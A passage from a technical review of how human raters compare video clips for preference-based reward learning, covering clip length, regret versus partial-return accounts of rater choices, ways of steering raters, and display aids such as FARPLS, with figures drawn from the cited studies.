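| 2 s | 4 s | 4.7 | 14.6 | 2.3 |
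| 4 s | 6 s | 7.2 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 s | 12 s | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Single frames do badly in every column because the rater spends nearly as long on a frame as on a short clip. Very long clips also do worse because the rater keeps watching after the answer is clear. The best length is in between, and it is shorter when the clips differ more, at about 4.4 seconds for the steady gap of 0.05 and 1.4 seconds for 0.2. When the lead changes at random, any length from 3 to 4.5 seconds is about equally good.

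The assumptions about time matter less. Suppose raters watch the clips one after the other, so that each second of clip length takes two seconds to watch, and the fixed time is only one second. The best lengths for the two steady gaps then fall to about 3.8 and 1.1 seconds.

If the model is roughly right, no single clip length is best for a whole training run. Short clips would be enough when one robot runs and the other falls over, and longer clips would help when both robots run well and are hard to rank. A program could use its reward models to estimate the difference in quality and set the clip length accordingly, though its estimates would be poor at the start of training.

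The model probably overstates the value of long clips. It measures how much information an answer gives about which clip is better overall, but leaves out the difficulty of working out which steps made it better. It also assumes that people remember the start of a ten-second clip as well as the end, and watch the hundredth clip as carefully as the first.

### Longer clips with simulated raters

Simulations can include the problem of assigning blame, since they measure how well the program learns in the end. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) varied clip length from 1 to 20 steps in small grid worlds, where an agent moves one square at a time towards a goal and squares can carry rewards or penalties. The clips showed random moves from random starting points.

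A program labelled the pairs, preferring either the clip with the higher partial return or the one with the lower regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Each kind of labeller had one version that always chose the better clip and another that sometimes made mistakes, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. For each dataset size, from 3 to 3,000 preferences, the researchers calculated the correlation between clip length and the number of tasks solved nearly perfectly. A correlation of 1 would mean that every increase in length raised that number.

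| Labeller | Mean correlation between length and success | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return, no mistakes | 0.80 | 0.016 |
| Partial return, with mistakes | 0.51 | 0.016 |
| Regret, no mistakes | 0.25 | 0.219 |
| Regret, with mistakes | 0.47 | 0.016 |

The correlations are based only on the order of the lengths, so they don't show how much the longer clips helped. Knox and colleagues judged from their charts that the improvement was large for the error-free partial-return labeller, smaller for the partial-return labeller with mistakes, and minor for the regret labeller with mistakes.

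Longer clips probably help this much because they allow comparisons that single moves don't. If a labeller never makes mistakes and compares single moves by their reward, its answers show only the order of the rewards. The program learns that one square is bad and another is worse, but not whether crossing two bad squares is better than crossing the worse one. Longer clips can include that comparison. If the labeller does make mistakes, its answers also show the size of the difference between rewards, because it makes fewer mistakes when the difference is large.

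The experiment supports the 2017 finding that longer clips are more helpful per clip. It can't test the finding about frames, because Knox and colleagues compared datasets with equal numbers of preferences, so the 20-step datasets showed 20 times as much behaviour as the one-step datasets. The experiment also can't show anything about people's time or attention, because the program labelled a 20-step clip as easily as a single move, without missing any of what happened. The researchers also collected preferences from people, but all of those clips had three steps.

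Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, kept the amount of footage constant instead. Their method trains the agent directly on preferences without a reward model. It assumes that raters judge both what a clip shows and how well the agent will probably do afterwards, and that they may misjudge the second part. For clips of $L$ steps and a total of $N$ steps of footage, the researchers prove that with probability $1 - \delta$ the error in estimating how good the agent's policy is stays below

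$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\,\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

Here $\nu$ is the largest error in the rater's guess about the future, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The first term grows with clip length because the same footage yields fewer clips, and doubling the length raises it by 41%. The second term shrinks because a longer clip leaves the rater less to guess. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the second term falls from 0.96$\nu$ for a five-step clip to 0.61$\nu$ for a 50-step clip.

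With more footage, the first term matters less and longer clips become worthwhile. Assmus and colleagues tried clips of 5 to 40 steps in Half-Cheetah with six amounts of footage, the largest 32 times the smallest. They averaged the results over 4,000 training runs and found that the best length rose steadily with the amount of footage.

No human project is likely to work on that scale. Even the smallest amount comes to about 560,000 timesteps over a training run, or nearly eight hours of video at 20 steps per second, and the program simulated 50 votes on every pair. The budget also counts only footage, so cutting a 40-step clip into eight clips of five steps adds nothing to it. With people, each extra pair takes time to understand a new scene and press a key. For the same amount of footage, the best clip length is therefore probably longer for human raters than in the simulation.

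### How fast can people judge a single action?

If raters spend much of their time understanding the scene, judging even one action should take a while. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) tested this with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers watched a program move through a maze and pressed one key for each correct move and another for each wrong one. The program moved every 1.5, 1.0 or 0.5 seconds, and 80% of its moves were correct.

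Many people could not keep up, and the researchers excluded those who had labelled fewer than half of the moves. The table gives the accuracy of the rest and the average comfort rating on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Time between moves | Participants | Set aside | Correct moves labelled correctly | Wrong moves labelled correctly | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 87 | 25% | 74% | 53% | 5.4 |
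| 1.0 s | 91 | 31% | 70% | 53% | 4.9 |
| 0.5 s | 103 | 43% | 56% | 22% | 3.9 |

Most participants said they would need 1.5 to 3 seconds, or longer, to label each move correctly. At 1.5 to 3 seconds per step, labelling a 25-step clip would take 38 to 75 seconds, while comparing two such clips takes a few seconds. The extra time would not all be wasted, because the rater would give 25 answers instead of one, each about a single step.

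Xu and colleagues describe 53% as only marginally better than random labelling, which is probably too harsh. The figures appear to count unlabelled moves as failures, so a person who labelled 60% of the wrong moves and got nearly all of those right would score close to 53%. The researchers wanted to show the advantages of reading people's reactions from brain waves (EEG), so they had little reason to make key presses easier.

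The task also differs from a comparison of clips in ways that could affect the time. The program set the pace and moved on whether or not the person had answered, while raters comparing clips can usually take as long as they like. The maze workers judged a continuous game, so they did not have to understand a new scene for each answer, but they had to decide whether a move was right without a second one to compare it with. At the fastest pace, they responded to correct moves after an average of 0.18 seconds, which is quicker than most people can react to something they see, so some of those key presses were probably late answers to the previous move.

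The 1.5 to 3 seconds is therefore not a measurement of the fixed time in the model above. But the result makes it unlikely that people could compare single frames many times faster than short clips. Christiano and colleagues also wrote that comparing short clips is nearly as fast as comparing individual states.

### The lengths that studies have used

Most studies with human raters use a single clip length. In *S-EPOA* (2024) and *STAIR* (2025), two papers on choosing clearer pairs for raters, the researchers did the comparisons themselves. For *STAIR*, they also judged whether two longer clips showed the same stage of a task. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a study in which people rated clips one at a time.

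| Study | Raters | What they judged | Timesteps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Contractors and researchers | Pairs, simulated robots | 15 to 60 | 1.5 |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Contractors and researchers | Pairs, Atari games | 25 | 1.7 |
| Knox and colleagues, 2022 | Crowd workers | Pairs, grid world | 3 | Not given |
| Dong and colleagues, 2023 | Crowd workers | Pairs, five attributes of a walker | Not given | About 3 |
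| White and colleagues, 2024 | 20 novices | Pairs and single clips, simulated robots | Not given | 1 to 2 |
| *S-EPOA*, 2024 | The researchers | Pairs, simulated robots | 50 | 1.5 |
| *STAIR*, 2025 | The researchers | Pairs, which is better | 20 | About 1 |
| *STAIR*, 2025 | The researchers | Pairs, same stage or not | 50 | About 2 |
| *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, 2026 | Study participants | Single clips, rated | 50 for Reacher, otherwise up to 200 | Not given |
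| *RoboGaze*, 2026 | Two annotators | Single clips, failures | Not given | Under 15 to over 80 |

Clips used to compare simulated robots have stayed between one and three seconds long since 2017. The original choice may have been a good one, or later researchers may have copied it. The researchers who compared 1.5-second clips for *S-EPOA* also knew the tasks well, so they would have needed less time than a newcomer to understand what they saw.

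In the 2026 rating study, by contrast, the designers considered 50-step clips too short to assess behaviour adequately, except in Reacher, where a whole attempt lasts only 50 steps. They limited clips to 200 steps, reasoning that much longer ones tend to be harder for programs to learn from, but they do not report testing this. Raters who see one clip at a time may also need longer clips, because they have no second clip for comparison.

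No published experiment seems to have shown human raters the same behaviour at several clip lengths and measured what changed. The closest evidence is from *RoboGaze*, where raters agreed less on longer clips, but those clips showed different attempts from the shorter ones, and these may have been harder to judge at any length.

Researchers could test the effect of clip length directly and fairly cheaply. They could cut clips of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 6 seconds around the same moments in one set of recordings and give each rater a random mix. Answer times would show where they begin to rise linearly with clip length, and repeated pairs would show whether people become more consistent with longer clips. To find out which length is best for training, researchers would then need to train agents on answers that took the same total rater time for each length, because using equal numbers of answers would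 favour the longer clips.

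## Do raters judge what the clip shows or what they expect to follow?

A clip usually ends before the consequences of the behaviour it shows, so two raters can choose differently without either making a mistake. Suppose one robot lurches forward and is about to topple when the clip stops, while another runs steadily but a little more slowly. A rater who counts only the distance covered on screen will choose the first robot, and a rater who imagines what happens next will choose the steadier one.

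The usual reward model assumes that people count only what is on screen, because the Bradley-Terry formula compares the clips' partial returns. Knox and colleagues argue that people tend instead to choose the clip with less regret, which is how far the agent fell short of the best it could have done.

### Equal rewards, unequal moves

Knox and colleagues open their paper with two clips from a task in which the agent loses one point per move until it reaches a goal. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. But the agent makes only the best possible moves in one clip and only bad moves in the other. Knox and colleagues suspect that their readers will prefer the clip with the best moves.

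Regret separates the two clips because it also takes account of where the agent starts and ends:

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

Here $V^*$ is the total reward an agent would collect from a given position if it made no mistakes from then on. Suppose both agents start five moves from the goal, and one moves two squares towards it while the other moves two squares away.

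| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible total from the start | −5 | −5 |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Best possible total from the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The second agent now needs seven more moves, so the best total it can still reach has dropped from −5 to −9. Using regret instead of partial return in the formula raises the predicted chance that a rater chooses the first clip from 50% to 98%.

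The two accounts can also favour different clips. In another of the paper's examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall when its clip ends, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The second clip has less regret, but the first has the higher partial return because the scrape loses points and the coming crash is not in the clip.

Partial return and regret always favour the same clip if both clips start in the same position and run to the end of the attempt, and chance plays no part. They can favour different clips when a program cuts attempts into pieces.

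When chance plays a part, a more general version of regret adds up how much each action lowers the agent's expected reward, regardless of the actual outcome. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return but still has some regret, because tickets cost more than they pay on average. This version assumes that raters judge the decision and ignore the luck. Both versions assume that raters can recognise good actions, which is less likely in tasks they don't know well.

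### What 50 people chose

To test which account better fits real answers, Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge a delivery van moving around a 10-by-10 grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the attempt. It lost one point for each move on ordinary road and two for each move on brick. Some squares also had a coin that added one point or a roadblock that took one away.

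Participants learned these values as amounts of money and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long, and could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell".

The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for scoring poorly on a test about the task, and another 35 for preferring hitting a sheep to not hitting one at least once. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 usable answers about 1,245 different pairs.

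The researchers then measured how well each account predicted these answers, with the same penalty used to fit reward models. The last column shows each average penalty as a typical probability that the account's formula gave to the answer people chose.

| Formula | Average penalty | Typical probability (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
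| Regret, with each part weighted to fit the answers | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted the answers better than partial return, but neither predicted them well. This is partly because of ties, each of which adds at least 0.693 to the total loss under any of these formulas. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which regret and partial return disagree, which may have widened the gap between their results.

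Relative to a weight of 1 for the rewards within a clip, the weights in the last row are 0.94 for the value of the end position and 0.53 for the value of the starting position. These raters apparently cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about what it earned on the way, and they only partly allowed for how good its starting position was.

A separate test supports this. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip in which the van's position improved more. The correlation was at least 0.3 in the two groups of pairs that were large and varied enough to test.

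Knox and colleagues also checked the 2017 assumption that a fixed share of answers is random. Estimating that share from the data did not improve the predictions at all. But they had already removed the raters who made the most obvious mistakes, so a fixed share might still be useful with unfiltered raters.

### Why the choice of formula affected the agent

The researchers next learned a reward function from the answers, without using the true one. With only the first round of answers, the partial-return formula always produced behaviour worse than random moves, while the regret formula always produced nearly perfect behaviour.

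The partial-return formula failed because it cannot detect a constant added to the reward for every step. Suppose the true reward is −1 per move, and the program tests a reward of +1 instead. The sum for every three-move clip rises by 6, so the gap between any two clips stays the same and the formula predicts the same answers. But at −1 per move the van should hurry to its destination, while at +1 it should drive around forever.

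In the first round, the two vans in a pair always made the same number of moves before any attempt ended, so the answers could not show whether an extra move was good or bad. The researchers therefore collected a second round of answers, solely to help the partial-return formula, and included pairs where one van finished earlier than the other. With both rounds combined, both formulas produced nearly perfect behaviour when the program had about 180 answers or more. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret formula succeeded more often.

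Researchers who rely on partial return in a task that can end early should therefore include pairs in which one clip ends sooner. Many avoid the problem by giving every attempt the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017.

The study covers one small task, whose reward the researchers had taught the raters. A three-move clip on a grid also makes it easy to see where the van could go next. It's harder to tell from 1.5 seconds of video whether a simulated robot is about to fall.

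### What the 2017 instructions asked for

Telling contractors to consider only events shown in the clip, as the 2017 instruction did, is close to telling them to judge by partial return. A contractor who followed it literally would choose the lurching robot if it fell after the clip ended.

The Atari rule about ignoring how the agent got into its situation is also compatible with regret, which subtracts the value of the starting position so that an agent is not penalised for beginning the clip in trouble. The two accounts differ over the end of the clip, where the 2017 instructions left out the part that Knox and colleagues' raters weighted at 0.94.

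It is unclear whether the contractors could follow this instruction, since nobody published a test of it. If they marked down a robot that was about to fall, the program could still learn something useful, which is to give a low reward to leaning too far. But it would be penalizing the lean itself, when the contractors only disliked the fall they expected to follow.

### Three ways to steer raters

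In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to answer in the way a given formula assumes, rather than looking for a formula that describes people better. In each experiment, they randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of two groups that they steered towards a particular account. Most of the experiments used the delivery task again.

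In the first experiment, people saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen while they compared clips, but they were not told to use it. Calculating this number requires the true reward, so the method can only show how far people can be influenced in principle.

In the second, participants learned to calculate the quantity themselves. They studied a worked example, practised on 12 pairs with feedback, and then judged 50 pairs without help. The question also changed. For partial return, for example, it became "which path has the highest score so far?"

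This training used the reward from the task that participants then judged, and researchers wouldn't normally know that reward. So in a follow-up, participants learned the rule in the delivery task and then applied it to a task with different point values, in which a spaceship travels to Earth. In practice, researchers could likewise train raters on an invented task whose reward they know.

The third experiment changed only the question, which can be done without knowing the reward. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

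The table shows the share of answers that each account predicts correctly if raters make no mistakes. In each cell, the first figure is for the control group and the second is for the group steered towards that account.

| Method | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret | Usable when the true reward is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% | No |
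| Teach the rule, same task | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% | Not in this form |
| Teach the rule, new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% | Yes |
| Change the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% | Yes |

Only the rises in the table are statistically significant; the two falls are not. People moved towards partial return in all four experiments, but towards regret only when they saw its value or had learned to calculate it in the same task.

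Without any steering, the choices of all four control groups matched regret better than partial return, which left less room to steer them towards regret. This also strengthens the earlier study's finding, because most delivery-task clips in the second and third experiments showed random moves, so the researchers had not picked them to test the two accounts against each other.

The size of the effects is less certain. The tests treat each comparison as independent, although most groups had only nine or ten people. In the first experiment, the groups may also have judged different mixes of pairs. On pairs in which one van finished early, the partial-return group gave 1,173 answers and the regret group gave 1,030, but the control group gave only 375. The later experiments avoided this by giving every group the same pairs.

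Exclusions were also uneven. In the second experiment, the researchers removed 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Learning to calculate regret may have helped people understand the task in general. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this cannot be the main explanation, because a group that understood the task better should have fitted both accounts best, and no group did.

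### The cost of teaching a rule

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to pay about $15 an hour, based on completion times in a pilot. They paid $7.50 for a session that included training in a rule and $3.75 for one that only changed the question, which implies sessions of about 30 and 15 minutes. At the 2017 experiments' rate of four seconds per comparison, the extra 15 minutes would be enough for about 225 answers. Training therefore adds a lot of time for someone who judges 50 pairs, but relatively little for a contractor who judges several thousand.

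Regret was also harder to learn. In the spaceship experiment, people taught the regret rule rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 for those taught partial return. They rated their ability to work out the quantity at 4.6, compared with 6.0. The researchers suspect that learning the calculation and then a second task tired people out. They suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, since the control groups leaned towards regret without any calculation.

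Changing the question is very easy, but the effects are hard to predict. Another experiment changed the question in a version of the delivery task with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, and compared regret with a measure that includes good and bad luck. Neither question moved people significantly towards the measure it was meant to favour. However, the question meant to draw attention to luck, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly improved the fit with regret.

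In most cases, agents trained on answers steered towards the formula reached nearly perfect behaviour more often than agents trained on the control group's answers. But on the delivery task, answers from the group trained in partial return produced comparatively poor agents, even though the group's match with partial return had risen by 22 points. The researchers attribute this to the fact that the formula is unaffected by a constant added to every step.

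### What raters think the agent can do

The regret account assumes that raters imagine perfect behaviour after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* proposes that they instead imagine the behaviour they believe the agent is capable of. The paper's example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver but worse for one who might go over the edge.

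Suppose a car earns 10 points for arriving by the short cliff road and 6 for arriving by the long road, and loses 50 if it falls. For a rater who thinks the car will fall one time in 100 on the short road, that road is worth 9.4 points on average (0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50). For a rater who thinks it will fall one time in ten, the short road is worth only 4. The first rater should choose the short road and the second the long one, although they want the same thing.

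The researchers confirmed in a human study that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affect their preferences, and that simple preparation can change those beliefs. In simulations, labellers who assumed perfect behaviour often produced worse agents than labellers with a more realistic view. For example, a rater who assumes perfect driving may prefer a road along a cliff, and a clumsy trained agent may then drive off it.

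Ideally, raters would judge the clips with the best agent in mind that training on those clips could produce. In practice, nobody knows in advance how good that agent will be. For a simple case in which raters judge single moves without error and hold a mistaken belief about one of them, the paper proves that the agent's expected return falls by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

$\delta$ is the size of the mistake about that move's value, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, as before. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a mistake of one point could lead to a loss of up to 100 points, so the guarantee is weak.

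Raters' beliefs about the agent may also change during a study. A rater who has just watched the agent fall 50 times may avoid the cliff road, then choose it an hour later after seeing the agent drive well. If researchers show the same pair twice to check whether raters agree with themselves, this change would look like an error.

### Disagreement without mistakes

Suppose two raters make no mistakes, but one judges by partial return and the other by regret, and the two rules favour different clips in 30% of pairs. The raters will agree on 70% of comparisons, and if each gives equal numbers of left and right answers, their kappa will be 0.4. Two careless raters could have the same kappa. Removing the rater who agrees less with the others would not make the remaining answers more accurate. More practice would not increase the two raters' agreement unless it taught them the same rule.

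Repeated pairs can help distinguish careless errors from differences over whether to judge what the clip shows or what is expected to follow. It can also help to look at which pairs raters disagree on. Careless errors can occur on any pair, but differences over the rule should be concentrated in pairs where one clip ends in a promising or dangerous position.

Label match has the same problem. In the experiment on question wording, 54.8% of the control group's answers matched partial return and 69.9% matched regret. Researchers would calculate an error rate of 45% or 30% from the same answers, depending on which rule they took as correct. Metcalf and colleagues compared their crowd's answers with partial returns, so some of the mismatches they found may have come from people who could see that a walker was about to fall.

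Researchers could test this on ordinary clips without knowing the true reward. One group of raters would see 1.5-second clips, and another would see the same clips plus the two seconds that follow. If raters in the first group tend to choose the clip that turns out better, they are probably judging what they expect to follow.

### Does steering change what people want?

Telling raters how to judge clips may make their choices fit a formula better by distorting the preferences that the program is supposed to learn. Someone asked to judge "immediate outcomes" may choose a clip of a car speeding towards a wall, although they don't want it to crash.

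Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change only how people turn their values into a choice between two clips, not the values themselves, which they call the underlying reward. On this view, a rater who chooses the speeding car correctly answers a narrower question. The program can still learn that crashes are bad, as long as other clips show the crash itself.

This is a reasonable defence if the program uses the formula that matches the question and the clips include the important consequences. If no clip shows a crash, the program will learn nothing about avoiding one from answers about immediate outcomes. The experiments also can't show whether steering changes people's personal values, because participants judged by a reward the researchers had taught them. People with their own ideas about how a household robot should behave might react differently to the same training.

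Participants noticed when a rule conflicted with their own judgment. In the second experiment, people who had learned the partial return rule rated how often they agreed with it at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for people who had learned the regret rule. Getting people to judge by regret should therefore meet less resistance, but it requires more computation, because the program has to estimate the best possible behaviour under every reward function it considers.

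Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting answers to both kinds of question, because each set of answers contains information that the other lacks. In an example from Knox and colleagues' paper, a safe option is worth nothing and a gamble is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10 points. Raters who judge outcomes without making mistakes will rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is 9 points or 11. Raters who judge decisions will prefer the safe option when the prize is 9, because the gamble then loses half a point on average, and prefer the gamble when the prize is 11, because it then gains half a point. But they will rate the gamble equally whether it wins or loses, so only the answers about outcomes show that winning is better.

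## Do side-by-side clips and on-screen aids make comparing easier?

Raters can only judge what they notice, and that depends partly on the display. This is true whether they judge by what a clip shows or by what they expect to follow. The table lists the main display choices. Its entries come from reasoning about what each display requires of a rater, and researchers have measured few of them.

| Choice | What it helps with | What it costs the rater |
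|---|---|---|
| Both clips at once | Seeing which robot is ahead | Splitting attention, so a brief stumble on one side can escape notice |
| One clip after the other | Watching each clip closely | Remembering the first clip, and twice the viewing time |
| Automatic looping | Catching what the rater missed the first time | Deciding when to stop watching |
| Pause and replay | Checking a single moment | Extra clicks and time |
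| Synchronized starts | Comparing speed and timing | Almost nothing, once both videos have loaded |
| Camera angle | Seeing the whole path from above, or distances at eye level | Guessing at whatever the angle hides |
| Buttons | Answering quickly | No way to express a strong or weak preference |
| Slider | Expressing how strong a preference is | Deciding on a position as well as a side |

Side-by-side clips should start together, because even a short delay can change which robot appears to be ahead. The earlier pair of robots ran at 5.1 and 5.0 metres per second. If the faster robot's video loads slowly and starts 0.3 seconds late, that robot appears about 1.4 metres behind after 1.5 seconds, when it should be slightly ahead.

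### Together or one after the other?

*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual arrangement as two clips that play simultaneously. Some studies of robots moving near people have instead shown the two behaviours one after the other. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025), participants watched a wheeled robot drive past a person in two different ways. A two-second label announced each drive. Participants couldn't replay the drives, and they couldn't answer until both had finished.

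*The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements* (2024) describes a layout with one movement on the left and the other on the right, played one after the other. Separate positions may help people remember which movement was which, but they still have to compare the second movement with their memory of the first.

Showing clips one after the other adds hours to a long job. With 1.7-second Atari clips, watching the second clip separately would add 2.6 hours to a run of 5,500 comparisons. A two-second label before each clip would add another 6.1 hours. Someone who judges 25 pairs would spend only about 2.4 extra minutes in total.

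Raters can probably remember a fall for a few seconds more easily than a slightly steadier stride, so showing clips one after the other would probably harm close comparisons most. None of these studies tested that, and it is hard to find a direct test of side-by-side against successive viewing with recordings of agents. Such a test would need to show the same pairs in both layouts, with and without replay, and repeat some pairs to measure consistency.

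Tests of audio and video quality offer indirect evidence. Jonell, Yoon and colleagues (2021) write in *HEMVIP* that people who rate videos in isolation may struggle to notice small differences, which are easier to spot when related recordings are assessed together. They adapted their method from MUSHRA, a standard for judging audio quality. The International Telecommunication Union had a similar standard for video, SAMVIQ, but withdrew it in early 2020.

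Here, "together" means only that Jonell and colleagues put the videos on one page. People still played them one at a time. Their reasoning therefore supports keeping both clips available to the rater, but it doesn't show that the clips should play at the same time.

### Does the camera angle change the answer?

De Heuvel and colleagues tested whether people prefer different behaviour when they see it from a different angle. Each of 31 people judged the same 25 pairs once in a virtual-reality headset, once in a video from above, and once in a video from the viewpoint of the person in the scene. The order of the views varied. Between any two views, people made the same choice on only 67% to 69% of pairs.

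The researchers conclude that preferences change with the interface. They may be right, but nobody judged a pair twice in the same view, so there is no baseline for the 67% to 69% agreement. If people made random errors on 19% of pairs in every view, their answers would agree 69% of the time even if the view had no effect. That error rate is believable for people who had to pick a side and couldn't replay anything.

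There is some sign that the viewing format affected people's choices. When someone chose differently in the two formats, the drive they chose in the flat videos tended to be shorter and straighter than the one they chose in virtual reality, and it sometimes passed closer to the person. Purely random errors would not consistently favour one kind of drive. But the researchers didn't test these differences for significance, because they had not controlled how the two drives in a pair differed.

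They also trained one agent on the answers from each view. The virtual-reality agent's closest distance to the person averaged 1.33 metres, compared with 1.20 metres for the agent trained on answers from the overhead view. Because they trained only one agent per view, this gap could come from the training rather than the answers.

Participants felt more confident in virtual reality than with either video, but this doesn't show that they judged better. Still, de Heuvel and colleagues sensibly recommend that a project keep to one view, because mixing views could add inconsistency to the data.

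### A habit of pressing left

Some raters may favour the left-hand clip or the one they saw last. The study of industrial robots randomised the clips' positions, which corrects for this bias but doesn't show how strong it is.

Researchers could distinguish a habit of choosing one side from guesswork by repeating pairs and swapping the clips in half of the repeats. Suppose a rater has no preference on 20% of pairs and always presses "left" for those, but answers the rest consistently. If the clips stay in place, the rater repeats every answer and self-consistency is 100%. If they are swapped, the rater contradicts all of the "left" answers and self-consistency drops to 80%. A rater who tossed a coin on those same pairs would average 90% whether or not the clips were swapped.

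The same problem could affect the comparison of camera angles. If the two drives in a pair always played in the same order, a habit of choosing the later one would have raised the agreement between views.

### What people miss in plain video

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) first built a plain interface, modelled on the 2017 one, to find out where raters struggle. Twelve people used it to compare videos of a robot arm picking up one of six cans and putting it in a bin. Nine videos gave 36 possible pairs, and the participants took an average of 15.4 minutes to compare them, or about 26 seconds per pair. They then watched a recording of their own screen and described what they had been thinking.

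One participant missed a light collision between the can and the table. Others weren't sure what to look for. One man treated knocking a can over as a serious fault because he assumed the robot couldn't pick it up again. He changed his priorities after he saw the robot pick up a fallen can.

Boredom set in quickly as well. One person called the work "incredibly tedious", and many kept asking how many pairs were left.

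### Adding keyframes and charts

Lyu and colleagues designed FARPLS to deal with these problems. It shows two videos side by side, with one button that plays both and separate controls for each. Other buttons mark keyframes, important moments such as a collision, the pick-up or the can's highest point. Resting the pointer on one of these buttons shows a still image, and clicking the button loops that part of the video. If both videos contain the event, they loop together.

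Charts show what is most unusual about each clip, such as a very long path taken by the arm. The program starts with pairs that differ widely, to show people the range of behaviour early. At regular intervals it repeats an earlier pair and displays praise if the rater gives the same answer, or a suggestion to take a break if not.

In the main study, 21 people used FARPLS and another 21 used plain side-by-side video with a progress bar. Each person judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats. Every clip showed an attempt that lasted at most eight seconds and succeeded, so raters never had the easy task of comparing a success with a failure.

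| Average | Plain video | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |
| Ease of forming criteria (1 to 7) | 4.67 | 5.62 |

FARPLS users were significantly more consistent but significantly slower, and they found it easier to decide what to judge by. The differences in effort and confidence were not significant, but the aids could still add some effort. With 21 people per group, a 95% confidence interval for the difference in effort ratings runs from about 1.2 points easier with FARPLS to about 0.7 points harder.

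The FARPLS group took 4.6 seconds longer per pair, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to people studying the added information. Both groups got faster during the session, and the FARPLS group sped up more, so the gap might narrow in a longer job.

Of the 21 people who watched plain video, seven said they had overlooked speed and eight the angle between the gripper and the can, though both were visible. Eighteen said they had overlooked power use and 14 the contact force, neither of which a video can show. The FARPLS users reported noticing all of these features, but that is weak evidence because the program had shown them the features.

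The two groups gave almost identical ratings, 4.00 and 3.90 out of 7, when asked whether they might have missed details. This is unsurprising, because people can't easily report what they failed to see. That difficulty is also a reason to measure consistency with repeated pairs instead of asking raters how well they think they did.

### Is the extra time worth it?

A slower answer can be worth the extra time if it contains more information. Suppose raters choose between two answers and make independent errors with probability $e$, so that they repeat an answer with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, as in the earlier example of self-consistency. A consistency of 0.79 then implies an error rate of 12%, and 0.89 implies 6%. Each answer gives $1 - H(e)$ bits of information, as in the discussion of clip length.

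| Derived figure | Plain video | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 12% | 6% |
| Bits per answer | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Seconds per answer | 11.7 | 16.3 |
| Bits per minute | 2.4 | 2.5 |

By this estimate, FARPLS gives 44% more information per answer but almost the same amount per minute. It would suit a project with few recordings, such as one that uses a real robot, where each pair has to yield as much information as possible. A project that can generate unlimited clips in a simulator would gain little.

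The difference between 2.4 and 2.5 bits per minute is too small to be meaningful. Each person's consistency is estimated from only ten repeats, and moving either group's average by one standard error changes its bits per minute by about 0.3.

The result also depends on the assumptions. Raters could answer that they had no preference, so some of the inconsistencies may be switches between a tie and a slight preference. Errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly over the pairs. If half of the pairs were so clear that nobody got them wrong, and the program could identify them, plain video would give 2.9 bits per minute and FARPLS 2.7.

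More seriously, the calculation treats a repeated answer as a sign of a correct one, but someone can give the same wrong answer twice by overlooking the same collision both times. If the keyframes help people see such events, the estimate undervalues FARPLS.

The charts could have the opposite effect. A rater who sees that one clip's path is unusually long may choose the other clip both times for that reason, without looking more closely at either video. The answers would then be more consistent because the rater followed the chart, much as printed returns may have influenced the volunteers in *Residual Reward Models*. Lyu and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the answers, so nobody knows which set would have produced the better agent.

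### Which aid made the difference?

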